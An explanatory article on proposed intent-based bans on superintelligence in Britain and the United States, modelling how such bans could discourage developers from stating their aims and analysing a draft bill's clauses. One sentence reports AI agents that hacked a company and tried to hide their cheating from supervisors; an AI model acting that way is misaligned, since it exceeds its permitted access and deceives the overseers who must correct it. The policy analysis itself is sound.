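# Intent-Based Bans on Superintelligence and What They Do to Developers' Candor

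## What an intent-based ban is and why it might punish candor

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since late 2025, campaigners and some legislators, mainly in Britain and the United States, have asked governments to stop anyone from building it. Under an intent-based ban, a developer's liability depends wholly or partly on whether it was aiming at superintelligence. The main alternative is a conduct-based trigger, which depends on what a developer does or what its system can do, regardless of the developer's stated goals. No legislature appears to have enacted an intent-based ban.

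An aim is easier to prove when the accused has announced it, and AI companies have announced that they aim to build superintelligence. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, says that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building it in the coming decade. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a speaker called it "the explicit goal of major AI companies". Legislators learned what they want to prohibit partly from the companies themselves, and critics of intent-based bans fear that the law would cut off this source. Once a company's stated aim (what it says it is trying to build, in public or in its own records) can help to convict it, the company has a reason to stop stating the aim while continuing the work.

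### Why drafters turn to intent

A ban on superintelligence covers something that nobody has built or knows how to measure. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a December 2025 answer in which Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence and around artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly equals human reasoning. Even a finished model can be hard to classify. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A regulator assessing a half-trained model would have less evidence than Brockman had.

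Timing makes this worse. If the law bans machines able to overpower the state, there is no conclusive proof that a company has built one until the machine exists.

Drafters can avoid the problem by regulating something measurable that comes earlier, such as the amount of computation used in training. Such rules take effect early, but they also cover much besides superintelligence. The American bill described below would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Leading commercial models crossed that threshold years ago. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Current systems arguably have that capacity already. Axios reported that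 the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors.

Most legislators do not want a ban that also covers coding assistants and drug discovery, which use the same chips and research methods that might lead to superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar, one of the American bill's two sponsors, spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs" on the day the sponsors unveiled it. Early on, the clearest difference between a superintelligence project and one of these others may be what the people in charge are trying to do. That makes intent an attractive test for a drafter who wants a narrow ban that applies early.

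### The proposals and their status

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a law prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It leaves the drafting to others and includes no test of intent, and no test of capability beyond a loose description of the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the statement was released on October 22, 2025, and lists among the first signatories Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, described it in its newsletter.

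ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its policy list in *The Direct Institutional Plan* opens with "Banning the deliberate development of superintelligence". The word "deliberate" makes this the plainest intent-based proposal of the group, though the list also includes capability bans and a licensing system that would not depend on anyone's goals. Elsewhere in British politics, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged the government to act by "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", and pursuit is hard to define without reference to a goal.

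According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI then wrote a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. It mixes the two approaches by defining the forbidden system by its capabilities and making guilt depend on the developer's state of mind. The bill forbids systems that can neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in ways that seriously damage national security. In the draft ControlAI published beforehand, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a person commits the main development offense either by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop such a system or by acting with reckless disregard to the risk of developing one.

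The bill has little prospect of becoming law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which has no government sponsorship, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The government declined to back this one, saying that it was not the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Burnham has since called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but this is a diplomatic principle, whereas Sobel's bill would create criminal offenses.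 Sobel has presented the bill partly as a way to make the government confront the threat.

The American proposal is, on its face, triggered by conduct rather than intent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and unveiled it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by capability alone, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a much lower bar than outperforming all of them, and a prosecutor could try to apply it to products now on the market. Intent may still matter, because the penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals, apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent"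 the ban, and criminal law ordinarily treats an attempt as intentional.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

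### States of mind, and what a statement can prove

Four legal terms recur in this debate. Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be superintelligent. The company acted with purpose if it was trying to produce that result. It acted with knowledge if it was practically certain the model would be superintelligent, whether or not it wanted that result. It acted with recklessness if it went ahead despite a serious risk that it knew of or, in some drafts, should have considered. Under strict liability, it is guilty because of what it did, regardless of its state of mind.

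To prove purpose, a prosecutor would look for statements that building superintelligence was the company's goal. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would look for warnings, because a chief executive who has said in public that superintelligence could kill everyone will struggle to claim ignorance of the risk. A ban that covers both purpose and recklessness, as ControlAI's draft does, therefore makes it legally risky for developers to be candid about their goals or about the dangers. Under strict liability, candor about either carries no such risk, at least until sentencing.

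None of these standards makes it a crime to say "we are building superintelligence." But a law can give people a reason to keep quiet even when it leaves speech legal, because what they say can become evidence against them. For example, a warehouse owner who tells a friend about a plan to burn the place down for the insurance money has usually committed no crime by talking, but if the warehouse burns, prosecutors can use the remark to help prove arson.

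The penalty on candor is the extra expected punishment a developer faces for stating its aim, compared with a developer that did the same work and said nothing. If courts would convict the silent developer 30% of the time and the outspoken one 70% of the time, the penalty is 40% of the sentence. If courts would convict both equally often, the penalty is zero, even if prosecutors often cite developers' public statements.

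### The objection, step by step

The case against intent-based bans is a causal chain, and different evidence bears on each link.

1. Stated aims raise the chance of conviction. This is true only where a statement adds something to the circumstantial evidence, meaning facts such as spending, hiring and research choices from which a court can infer an aim that nobody declared. Past trials under other laws are the natural test. The objection gains if courts convicted outspoken defendants and acquitted quiet ones who had done much the same, and it loses if judges routinely inferred the aim from conduct. Loose usage could also drain the word of its value as proof. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. If the word comes to mean AI in general, a company that uses it has admitted very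 little.

2. Companies foresee the danger. Large developers employ lawyers who read bills, so this looks likely, but it needs evidence too: internal guidance on what staff may write, say, or changes of wording that follow a bill's progress. Continued frankness under a credible threat of prosecution would count against it. Brockman's remark about Astra, made around the time Sanders announced the American bill, is too weak to count for much. AGI is a lesser claim than superintelligence, and a bill with long odds threatens almost no expected punishment.

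3. Companies then scrub or relabel. Scrubbing is removing or avoiding words that could later prove a prohibited aim; relabeling is giving the same project a different name or declared purpose. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary who supports a ban, believes that something similar is already happening. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne writes that AI chief executives have often acknowledged the risk of extinction but now "prefer to cloud the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation". Browne gives no examples. If the charge is right, it helps the critics less than it seems to, since it would show companies growing vaguer with no intent-based ban in force. The informative comparison is between words and work. A company that drops superintelligence from its mission statement while its budget and research program stay the same has relabeled.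 If the research changes as well, the ban has done its job.

4. Outsiders lose information. Here it matters who the outsiders are. A regulator with power to enter offices and demand records, which ControlAI's draft would create, might end up knowing more than regulators know today. Journalists, voters and investors have no such power and depend on what companies and their staff choose to say. Some staff now say a good deal. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, who called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. An employer that feared a charge of recklessness would have a motive to discourage such remarks, and to discourage engineers from putting their worries in writing at all. To confirm the loss, one would want to see outsiders' beliefs about what companies are building become less accurate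 after candor became expensive. If the old announcements were mostly marketing, or if leaks and technical papers filled the gap, the loss was small.

5. Developers that were already quiet lose least. They have nothing to delete, and a prosecutor searching their archives finds nothing to quote. For this to matter, developers doing similar work must differ a good deal in what they have said about it. A survey of their public statements can check that. The advantage shrinks if prosecutors can build a case from conduct, or if the law contains a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as established once another fact is proved.

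How much the objection weakens depends on which link fails. If stated aims add nothing at trial, candor carries no penalty and the whole objection fails. If quiet developers turn out to have no advantage, only the complaint about fairness fails, and the public may still lose information. Scrubbing also has limits, since a company that edits its website still cannot recall old interviews. A developer that has talked about superintelligence for ten years therefore gets less protection from going quiet than a new company gets from never starting.

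### The defenders' case

Defenders of intent-based bans argue that conduct alone can be ambiguous. Two companies might train models of the same size on the same chips, one to sell a better coding assistant and the other to build a system that will design its own successors until they surpass every human. A law that ignores aims must stop both or permit both. Criminal law also uses intent to distinguish murder from accidental killing, and a company's own account of its goals is among the best evidence of intent a court could have. On this view, the law punishes the outspoken company for trying to do something unlawful, not for its honesty, and that honesty makes the court's finding more accurate.

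The hardest case for this argument is a superintelligence that nobody set out to build. If ordinary commercial competition produces it through a series of better assistants, each company's aim may be lawful throughout, and a test of purpose will misclassify the companies. ControlAI's draft covers recklessness for cases of this sort. Defenders would have a stronger case with evidence that companies that declare the goal do different research from those that do not. If their research is similar, the declaration shows little except which companies are willing to talk about the goal.

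Defenders also point out that statements of intent come early. A founder announces the goal when raising the first round of money, perhaps years before any model is dangerous, and an investigator can act on the announcement while there is still time to stop the project. A test of finished capability doesn't give this early warning. But the advantage depends on companies continuing to announce their goals, and critics predict that they will stop. The argument from ambiguity is not vulnerable in the same way, because old records may still help a court sort past conduct after new announcements stop.

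Whether developers would stop declaring their ambitions depends on how much they would lose by staying quiet. Declaring a large ambition attracts researchers who want to work on the hardest problem available and persuades investors to fund years of losses. It also tells thousands of employees what they are working toward, which is hard to do in veiled language. In Washington it currently brings political favor too: Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A company that gives investors one account of its plans and a regulator another risks a fraud case on top of the original charge. Defenders of the ban conclude that many developers would keep talking, or would lose a lot by stopping. Researchers could test this by checking whether outspoken developers hire and raise money on better terms than comparable quiet ones, and whether firms in other industries went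 silent when their statements became a legal risk. Silence would probably hurt some developers more than others. One that funds its research from an existing business has less need to impress investors than a start-up does, so it could stay quiet more easily.

A ban might have some effect even without prosecutions. Researchers generally like to do work that they can describe to their friends and publish under their own names, so developers who hide a project's purpose may have trouble keeping them. If so, the ban would slow the work down even when developers scrub their records of any intent to build superintelligence. But hiding the purpose could also help recruitment, because a project relabeled as medical research might attract people who would have refused to work on superintelligence.

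## What theory predicts about speech and proof

Critics and defenders of intent-based bans disagree about how much a developer gains and risks by talking about superintelligence. A small model can show when, and for which developers, silence is the better choice. Every number in the model is illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

### When silence pays

Suppose the law bans the pursuit of superintelligence and a developer pursues it anyway. Let F be the fine, p1 the chance of conviction if the developer has stated its aim, and p0 the chance if it has not. Let B be the developer's benefit from stating its aim: cheaper capital, better recruits, and employees who know what they are working toward.

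A developer that speaks expects to pay p1F in fines, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay p0F and gives up B. Speaking is worthwhile only if B exceeds (p1 − p0)F, the penalty on candor expressed in money. Each developer will choose the cheaper course, so pursuing superintelligence costs it the smaller of p1F and p0F + B.

Suppose the fine F is £2 billion, and the probability of being fined is 0.4 for a developer that speaks (p1) and 0.1 for one that stays silent (p0). Expected fines are then £800 million for speaking and £200 million for silence, so the penalty on candor is £600 million. A silent developer also loses the value of the publicity. Developers that value publicity at £300 million or £50 million would both stay silent, because silence costs them £500 million or £250 million in total, less than the £800 million for speaking.

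Suppose instead that courts refused to hear statements of aim, so that the chance of conviction was 0.1 whatever a developer said. Developers would then have no reason to stop stating their aims, and each would face an expected cost of £200 million.

| Value of stating the aim (B) | Response when statements count as evidence | Cost of pursuing superintelligence | Cost if courts ignored statements |
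|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | Goes quiet | £250 million | £200 million |
| £300 million | Goes quiet | £500 million | £200 million |
| £900 million | Keeps talking | £800 million | £200 million |

The ban still deters developers after they go quiet, and deters them more than a ban that ignored statements would, because they also lose the value of publicity. Suppose a project is worth £400 million to its owner before any ban, publicity included. If courts ignored statements, both of the quieter developers in the table would go ahead. If courts admit statements, the developer with £300 million at stake in publicity gives up, since the project now costs more than it is worth. The one with £50 million at stake carries on in private. Defenders of intent-based bans would hope for this extra deterrence, but the developer that continues is the one that had least need to explain itself.

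Raising the fine discourages candor further. At £4 billion, the penalty on candor doubles to £1.2 billion, and even the developer with £900 million at stake stops talking. Better investigation has the opposite effect. If prosecutors learn to prove the aim from conduct, so that p0 rises to 0.35 under the original fine, the penalty on candor falls to £100 million. The developer with £300 million at stake starts talking again and bears £800 million, while the one with £50 million at stake stays quiet and bears £750 million. Deterrence is higher for both, and the quiet developer loses most of its advantage. This improvement may be hard to achieve, because drafters turned to intent when they found conduct so hard to interpret.

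The model also assumes that p0 stays at 0.1 once developers stop talking, which may overstate the ban's effect. Investigators can use announcements to decide where to look, even when courts won't admit them as evidence. If investigators lose those leads and p0 falls to 0.05, the developer with £50 million at stake bears only £150 million, less than if courts had ignored statements. Using statements as evidence would then weaken the ban against the developer that critics worry about. This could matter a good deal for an unknown start-up, but it matters little for the few companies that run the largest training projects, because investigators already know who they are.

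### What a statement proves, and what silence proves

A prosecutor has a different problem, deciding how much to infer from what a developer says or leaves unsaid. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, gives the answer. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false.

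Suppose 100 of 200 developers are aiming at superintelligence, so the probability that any given developer has that aim is 0.5 before we consider what it says. Before the ban, 80 of those 100 state the aim, as do five of the other 100, perhaps to impress investors. After the ban, only eight developers with the aim and one without it still state it.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
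| Developers with the aim that state it | 80 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Developers without the aim that state it | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Probability of the aim, given a statement | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Probability of the aim, given silence | 0.17 | 0.48 |

A developer's statement is almost as good evidence after the ban as before it, but prosecutors now seldom have one. The ban weakens silence as evidence much more. Before the ban, 115 developers were silent and only 20 of them had the aim, so silence was a fair sign that a developer did not have it. Afterward, 191 are silent and 92 of them have the aim, so silence barely changes the probability that a developer has it. An outsider who sorted the 200 developers by their public statements alone would have misjudged 25 before the ban and would misjudge 93 after it, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

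These results depend on the starting numbers. If only one developer in ten had the aim, a statement would raise the probability that the speaker had it to 0.64 before the ban and 0.47 after it, because idle boasts from developers without the aim would make up much of the talk. A ban could also make statements more convincing if it silenced nearly all the boasters. If one in 1,000 developers without the aim still claimed to have it, and eight in 100 developers with the aim still said so, a statement would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.99.

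In practice prosecutors would combine silence with circumstantial evidence. Suppose investigators find a research program that is four times as common among developers with the aim as among those without it, and that this evidence is independent of what developers say. For a silent developer, the program would raise the probability that it has the aim to 0.46 before the ban and to 0.79 after it. The probability is higher after the ban because silence is no longer evidence of innocence. So p0 may rise somewhat as silence becomes normal, and a quiet developer may get less protection than it expected.

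But 0.79 is well short of what a criminal court would want. If the court required a probability of 0.95, the evidence of conduct against a silent developer would have to be about twenty times as common among developers with the aim as among those without it. With a statement from the developer, evidence less than two and a half times as common would be enough. This difference is the practical reason that p1 exceeds p0.

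### Why silence doesn't amount to a confession

A regulator might reply that it will assume the worst about any developer that refuses to explain itself. Economists have a well-known argument that this works. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may be vague on the label but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the full number. Economists call this unraveling, because each seller that discloses gives buyers more reason to think badly of those that stay silent.

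Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he never has to let a product be undervalued. The buyer's beliefs must also be right on average, so if no product is undervalued, none can be overvalued, and the salesman gains nothing by concealment. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe regulatory decisions and courtroom battles.

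Under a ban on superintelligence, the good news a developer could disclose to the regulator is that it lacks the forbidden aim. If unraveling worked here, every developer without the aim would prove it, and the regulator could treat the rest as guilty. Silence would then be as damaging as an admission, so p0 would equal p1 and candor would carry no extra penalty. The critics' whole objection therefore depends on unraveling failing.

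A developer cannot easily prove that it lacks an aim. Grossman's argument requires facts that somebody can check afterward at almost no cost, such as the weight of a diamond, and he contrasted these with a seller's promise that a product will make the buyer happy, which no third party can easily verify. "We are not trying to build superintelligence" is more like the promise of happiness. Guilty and innocent developers can both say it, so a regulator that hears it from everyone learns nothing. Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back, and acknowledged that this was an extreme assumption. For it to hold here, a regulator would have to know whether it had seen every relevant memo.

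Even where proof is possible, it may be too expensive. Verrecchia's 1983 model of corporate disclosure adds a cost of disclosing. Suppose a box of Grossman's apples is equally likely to hold any number from zero to 100, and a credible label costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will leave the box unlabeled, and buyers will pay for ten, the average among unlabeled boxes. Buyers then can't tell an empty box from one that holds 19 apples. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a credible label might be opening its research plans to inspectors. That would risk exposing trade secrets to competitors, so an innocent developer may reasonably prefer to live with some suspicion.

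Ignorance can also make silence hard to interpret. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but wouldn't help competitors. In Dye's model, they can do this because outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. Suppose one apple seller in five has never counted the apples. With the same range of quantities and no cost of labeling, sellers who know they have fewer than about 31 will leave their apples unlabeled, as the sellers who don't know must. AI developers can be ignorant in a similar way. A company may not know whether its research will lead to superintelligence, and its founders may disagree about whether they want it to. If some developers have no settled aim, a vague answer from one of them isn't proof of concealment.

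Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that the models of Verrecchia and Dye are special cases of a single theory. In it, each company has its own cost of disclosure, which it knows and outsiders can only guess. If the cost is the same for everyone, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero for some companies and infinite for others, the result is Dye's. In general a company discloses when its true value, minus its cost, is at least the price that the market puts on silence. That price is the average value of the companies that stay silent:

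P = E(x | x < P + c)

Here x is the company's value, c its cost of disclosure, P the price of silence, and E the average over companies that meet the condition after the bar. The costs can include verification, reactions from regulators and competitors, and the risk of litigation. The model fits an intent-based ban well because developers would differ in their exposure to prosecution, and outsiders would not know by how much. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Earnings forecasts differ greatly from criminal admissions, so this finding supports the general form of the theory but provides little evidence about the size of the effect under a ban.

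Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive disclosure costs when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because companies will pay a good deal to avoid being mistaken for the worst. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the differences between companies adjacent in quality keep shrinking and any cost at all rules out full disclosure. Under a ban, the outcome would depend on how badly the authorities treated silent developers as a group. Innocent developers would gladly pay for an inspection that cleared their names if the authorities raided every silent developer, but few would bother if the authorities did nothing.

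### One statement, two audiences

An aim that worries a regulator may attract investors. An investor looking for the most ambitious AI company would welcome the aim of building superintelligence, and would think a company timid if it wouldn't state that aim. Unraveling can therefore explain why so many developers announce the aim when the law permits it. A ban would add legal risk to the same announcement. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds that a company may keep quiet when it is unsure what its audience wants to hear. A developer giving an interview after a ban would be speaking to both investors and prosecutors, and could not control which of them used its statements.

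Investors' reactions also mean that B isn't fixed. On the figures above, an investor's estimate of the probability that a developer has the aim rises from 0.17 to 0.94 if the developer states it before the ban. After the ban, when nearly everyone is quiet, stating it raises the estimate from 0.48 to 0.89, so the gain has shrunk by almost half. A developer that valued publicity at £700 million would at first have kept talking, since that exceeds the £600 million penalty on candor. If B shrinks in proportion to the gain, its publicity is worth only about £370 million once its competitors have gone quiet, and it goes quiet too.

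Silence could spread this way even among developers that the simple model predicts will keep talking. The same process can also keep an industry open, since the only silent company attracts attention. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when disclosure is expensive, near-universal disclosure and near-universal silence can both be stable outcomes. This casts doubt on the standard prediction that higher costs always reduce disclosure. AI developers have so far been fairly open about their goals, which may make their openness more durable than the payoff model implies. But if that openness were lost, it might return slowly, even if legislators later repealed the ban.

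### Past statements and other complications

The payoff model assumes that no developer has spoken about superintelligence before, but several have said a great deal and cannot withdraw it. Suppose that old interviews and fundraising documents would keep an outspoken developer's chance of conviction at 0.3 even if it stopped mentioning superintelligence. Going quiet would then save it only a tenth of £2 billion, or £200 million. If it values publicity at £300 million, it will keep talking, at an expected cost of £800 million. A newcomer that values publicity the same will keep quiet, at an expected cost of £500 million.

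Past statements ease one of the critics' complaints and make another worse. Developers that have already spoken publicly continue to do so, because silence would gain them little. But they are also worse off than a newcomer doing the same work, because of things they said when saying them was harmless. How long this lasts depends on how quickly old statements lose their force as evidence of intent. A ban would punish what developers do after it takes effect, and a defense lawyer would argue that the company had since changed its mind. Publicly renouncing the goal, sincerely or not, would help that argument.

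Internal records have much the same effect as old interviews. If seized emails alone would give a 0.35 chance of conviction, a developer that stops making speeches saves only £100 million. To gain much from silence, it would also have to censor its internal messages, leaving its engineers to coordinate a huge project without naming its purpose. For some developers, that may be the largest part of B.

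The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker. The company receives the capital and the recruits, but under a criminal ban its executives may face prison. A chief executive might therefore stop talking about superintelligence even when talking would still benefit the company overall. But founders who have built their reputations on that goal may enjoy talking about it more than their shareholders would like.

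A more formal model of an industry in which speaking attracts punishment supports some of these predictions. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, studied companies that may publicize their environmental successes and hide their failures, while an activist audits them and punishes selective boasting. Pressure from the activist reduces misleading claims. It leads companies with poor expected records to disclose more, but it stops some of those with good expected records from disclosing anything. Lyon and Maxwell motivated the model partly by comparing two oil companies. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which often publicized its efforts against global warming, but gave less attention to Exxon, a prominent climate skeptic.

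The parallel with AI is incomplete. Lyon and Maxwell's activist punishes a company for misleading the public, which can make the remaining claims more honest. An intent-based ban has no clear equivalent of this benefit, because a developer that announces a forbidden aim is telling the truth. In both cases, though, if speaking attracts scrutiny and silence does not, some companies with nothing to hide will also choose silence.

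A legislature could try to reverse the incentive by punishing developers for hiding their aims. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled companies that face costly litigation for withholding bad news and sometimes disclose it early to avoid being sued. But once people expect bad news to come out, they start to read silence as good news, so companies with something to hide can benefit from staying silent. Companies in good shape also stop paying to prove it, because their silence already suggests it. In a version of the model with a whistleblower who earns a reward for exposing concealment, some concealment remains however large the penalty. If nobody hid anything, the whistleblower would stop looking, and companies would have reason to hide things again. Even so, Marinovic and Varas conclude that a stricter legal environment can improve the flow of information, especially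 where disclosing good news is expensive.

Courts could also shrink the penalty on candor by changing how they determine intent. In *Antitrust Intent*, Cass and Hylton (2001) argue that judges in American monopolization cases should infer intent from a company's actions and their necessary consequences, rather than search its memos for evidence of its state of mind. (Microsoft, the defendant in their main case study, helped fund the work.) Judge Learned Hand went further, declaring that "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing." Someone might similarly argue that a company that spends billions on a machine designed to improve its own successors knows what it is doing.

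If courts took this approach to superintelligence, p0 and p1 would converge, and developers could speak freely. The model does not determine where they would meet. Cass and Hylton favor a demanding standard, under which the overwhelming purpose of the conduct must be to reduce competition, because they want to protect companies whose conduct mixes harm with benefits to consumers. Frontier AI research has the same mix. Under an equally demanding standard, p1 would probably fall toward 0.1, and every developer in the table would bear £200 million. A looser standard would keep p0 high but convict more companies that only wanted to sell coding assistants. Ignoring what companies say can make candor safe, but unless evidence of conduct improves, it also weakens deterrence or leads to more wrongful convictions.

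### Whether the chill is part of the purpose

A supporter of a ban could say that making the work harder to talk about is a large part of the ban's purpose, rather than a side effect that happens to deter, as it has appeared so far. In the blog post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024), who disclaims any expertise in policy, asks how a government might prohibit research aimed at systems that are generally more capable than humanity. TsviBT argues that such a law would slow the research even if people could physically evade it, because researchers mostly want work that they can publish and that their society regards as good or at least neutral. A police force that felt it had a mandate to investigate such projects might discourage people further, even if it had to find some loosely related crime to charge.

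One of TsviBT's sketches would make it illegal to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making AGI. A company could quickly rewrite the job description, so the ban looks hopeless as a rule of evidence. It makes more sense as a way of discouraging research, since the employer would have to explain to new employees why the advertisement avoided mentioning AGI.

This argument changes how the payoff model should count the effects of silence. The developer with £300 million at stake in publicity lost that sum by going quiet. Critics would point to the information the public lost as well, but on TsviBT's reasoning, the developer's weaker recruitment means the law is working as intended. The law may also deter researchers from joining developers that were always quiet. Suppose this costs every developer another £150 million, whatever it says in public. The costs for the two quieter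 developers in the table would then rise from £250 million and £500 million to £400 million and £650 million. The one that needs publicity least would still pay less, but its relative advantage would be smaller.

How well an intent-based ban works depends on what researchers stop discussing. If they stop publishing methods, competitors can't build on their results, and progress slows across the field. If they keep publishing methods and only stop mentioning superintelligence, the work can continue at nearly full speed while the public knows less about where it is heading. The ban mainly discourages statements of purpose, so it could easily produce the second outcome. A developer might present a paper on self-improving systems as a contribution to office software and lose very little by doing so.

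Deceiving the researchers would be harder. People who design a system usually have some idea what it is for, and a company that misleads them loses much of the coordination it would get from stating its aim. If it tells them the truth, it exposes them to the stigma that TsviBT is counting on. Some will leave or refuse to join, but they will tend to be the people who care most about the law and about what others think of their work. They may also have been the most likely to object when a project became dangerous.

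## How draft laws treat what developers say

How much a law penalizes candor depends on what prosecutors must prove and what evidence they can use. The British bill written by ControlAI addresses a developer's state of mind in more detail than any other current proposal, so its clauses are worth reading closely.

The wording discussed here comes from the draft that ControlAI published before Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. The introduced version appears close to that draft. Pinsent Masons quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from the draft's by one word, and the prohibition that Stan quotes matches the draft's opening description of its purpose. Neither passage concerns intent or reporting, so the details of those provisions may have changed.

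### What counts as intending to build superintelligence

Clause 7 makes it an offense to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence. Facilitation includes any activity designed to materially improve a "precursor skill", so a prosecutor may not need a document or a witness naming superintelligence as the goal. Clause 5 names four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction.

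A prosecutor might therefore never need to mention superintelligence. Suppose a security company wants its AI to find weaknesses in clients' networks, and sets a target of doubling the number of test networks the AI can break into unaided. The company has arguably designed an activity to improve a precursor skill. The incriminating words are in its product plan, so deleting "superintelligence" from its website would not help.

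This weakens the critics' prediction that companies could escape by dropping one word, but it also gives companies a reason to censor more of what they write. Outsiders learn more from technical targets and test scores than from a mission statement, and engineers can't easily work without them. Some evidence would remain however much companies censored. For example, code that rewards a model each time it breaks into a server shows what the training was for.

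Clause 7 is also meant to stop developers from relabeling their work. A developer charged with intentional development can't defend itself by showing that it hoped to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". For example, a company that deliberately trains a hacking agent can't defend itself by calling the agent part of a medical project.

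Developers could get a good deal more protection under clause 7 from saying very little about what a training run is for than from labeling it falsely, which gives them little. Suppose a company trains a model on ordinary programming and the model becomes skilled at hacking as a side effect. The company can argue that it never designed the training to have that result. The rule against excuses doesn't defeat this argument, because the company is denying part of the offense, which the prosecution must prove. The prosecution might rebut the argument with an old message from an engineer predicting that the training "should help with hacking too."

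The draft's treatment of automated AI research depends even more directly on aims. Clause 6 covers "precursor accelerants", each defined as a technological or scientific "objective" that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if achieved. Ministers must put automated AI research on the list, defined as the objective of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. Clause 14 makes it an offense to engage intentionally in activities that fall within that description, with the same maximum penalties as for developing superintelligence itself.

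A company that announces this objective, as some leading developers have, gives prosecutors an important part of their case against it. They would still have to show that the company was doing the work in Britain and that the AI had enough autonomy. They could look for evidence of both in its experiment logs, which a research company can hardly avoid keeping. The announcement would matter most early in a project, when the company had made some preparations but done little automated research.

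Clause 6 also gives developers an incentive to write more. An AI system has material autonomy only if it influences the direction or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A manager who clicks "approve" before every stage might take the whole program outside the definition. ControlAI anticipated this problem in clause 5, where "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't stop a skill from counting as independent, but clause 6 has no similar wording. A well-advised company would therefore create a large archive of approvals, and outsiders would learn little from it about who was really directing the research.

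### Recklessness and written warnings

A developer that never meant to build superintelligence can still commit the main offense through recklessness. Under clause 8, prosecutors must show a substantial risk that its activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. They must also show that the developer failed to give that risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

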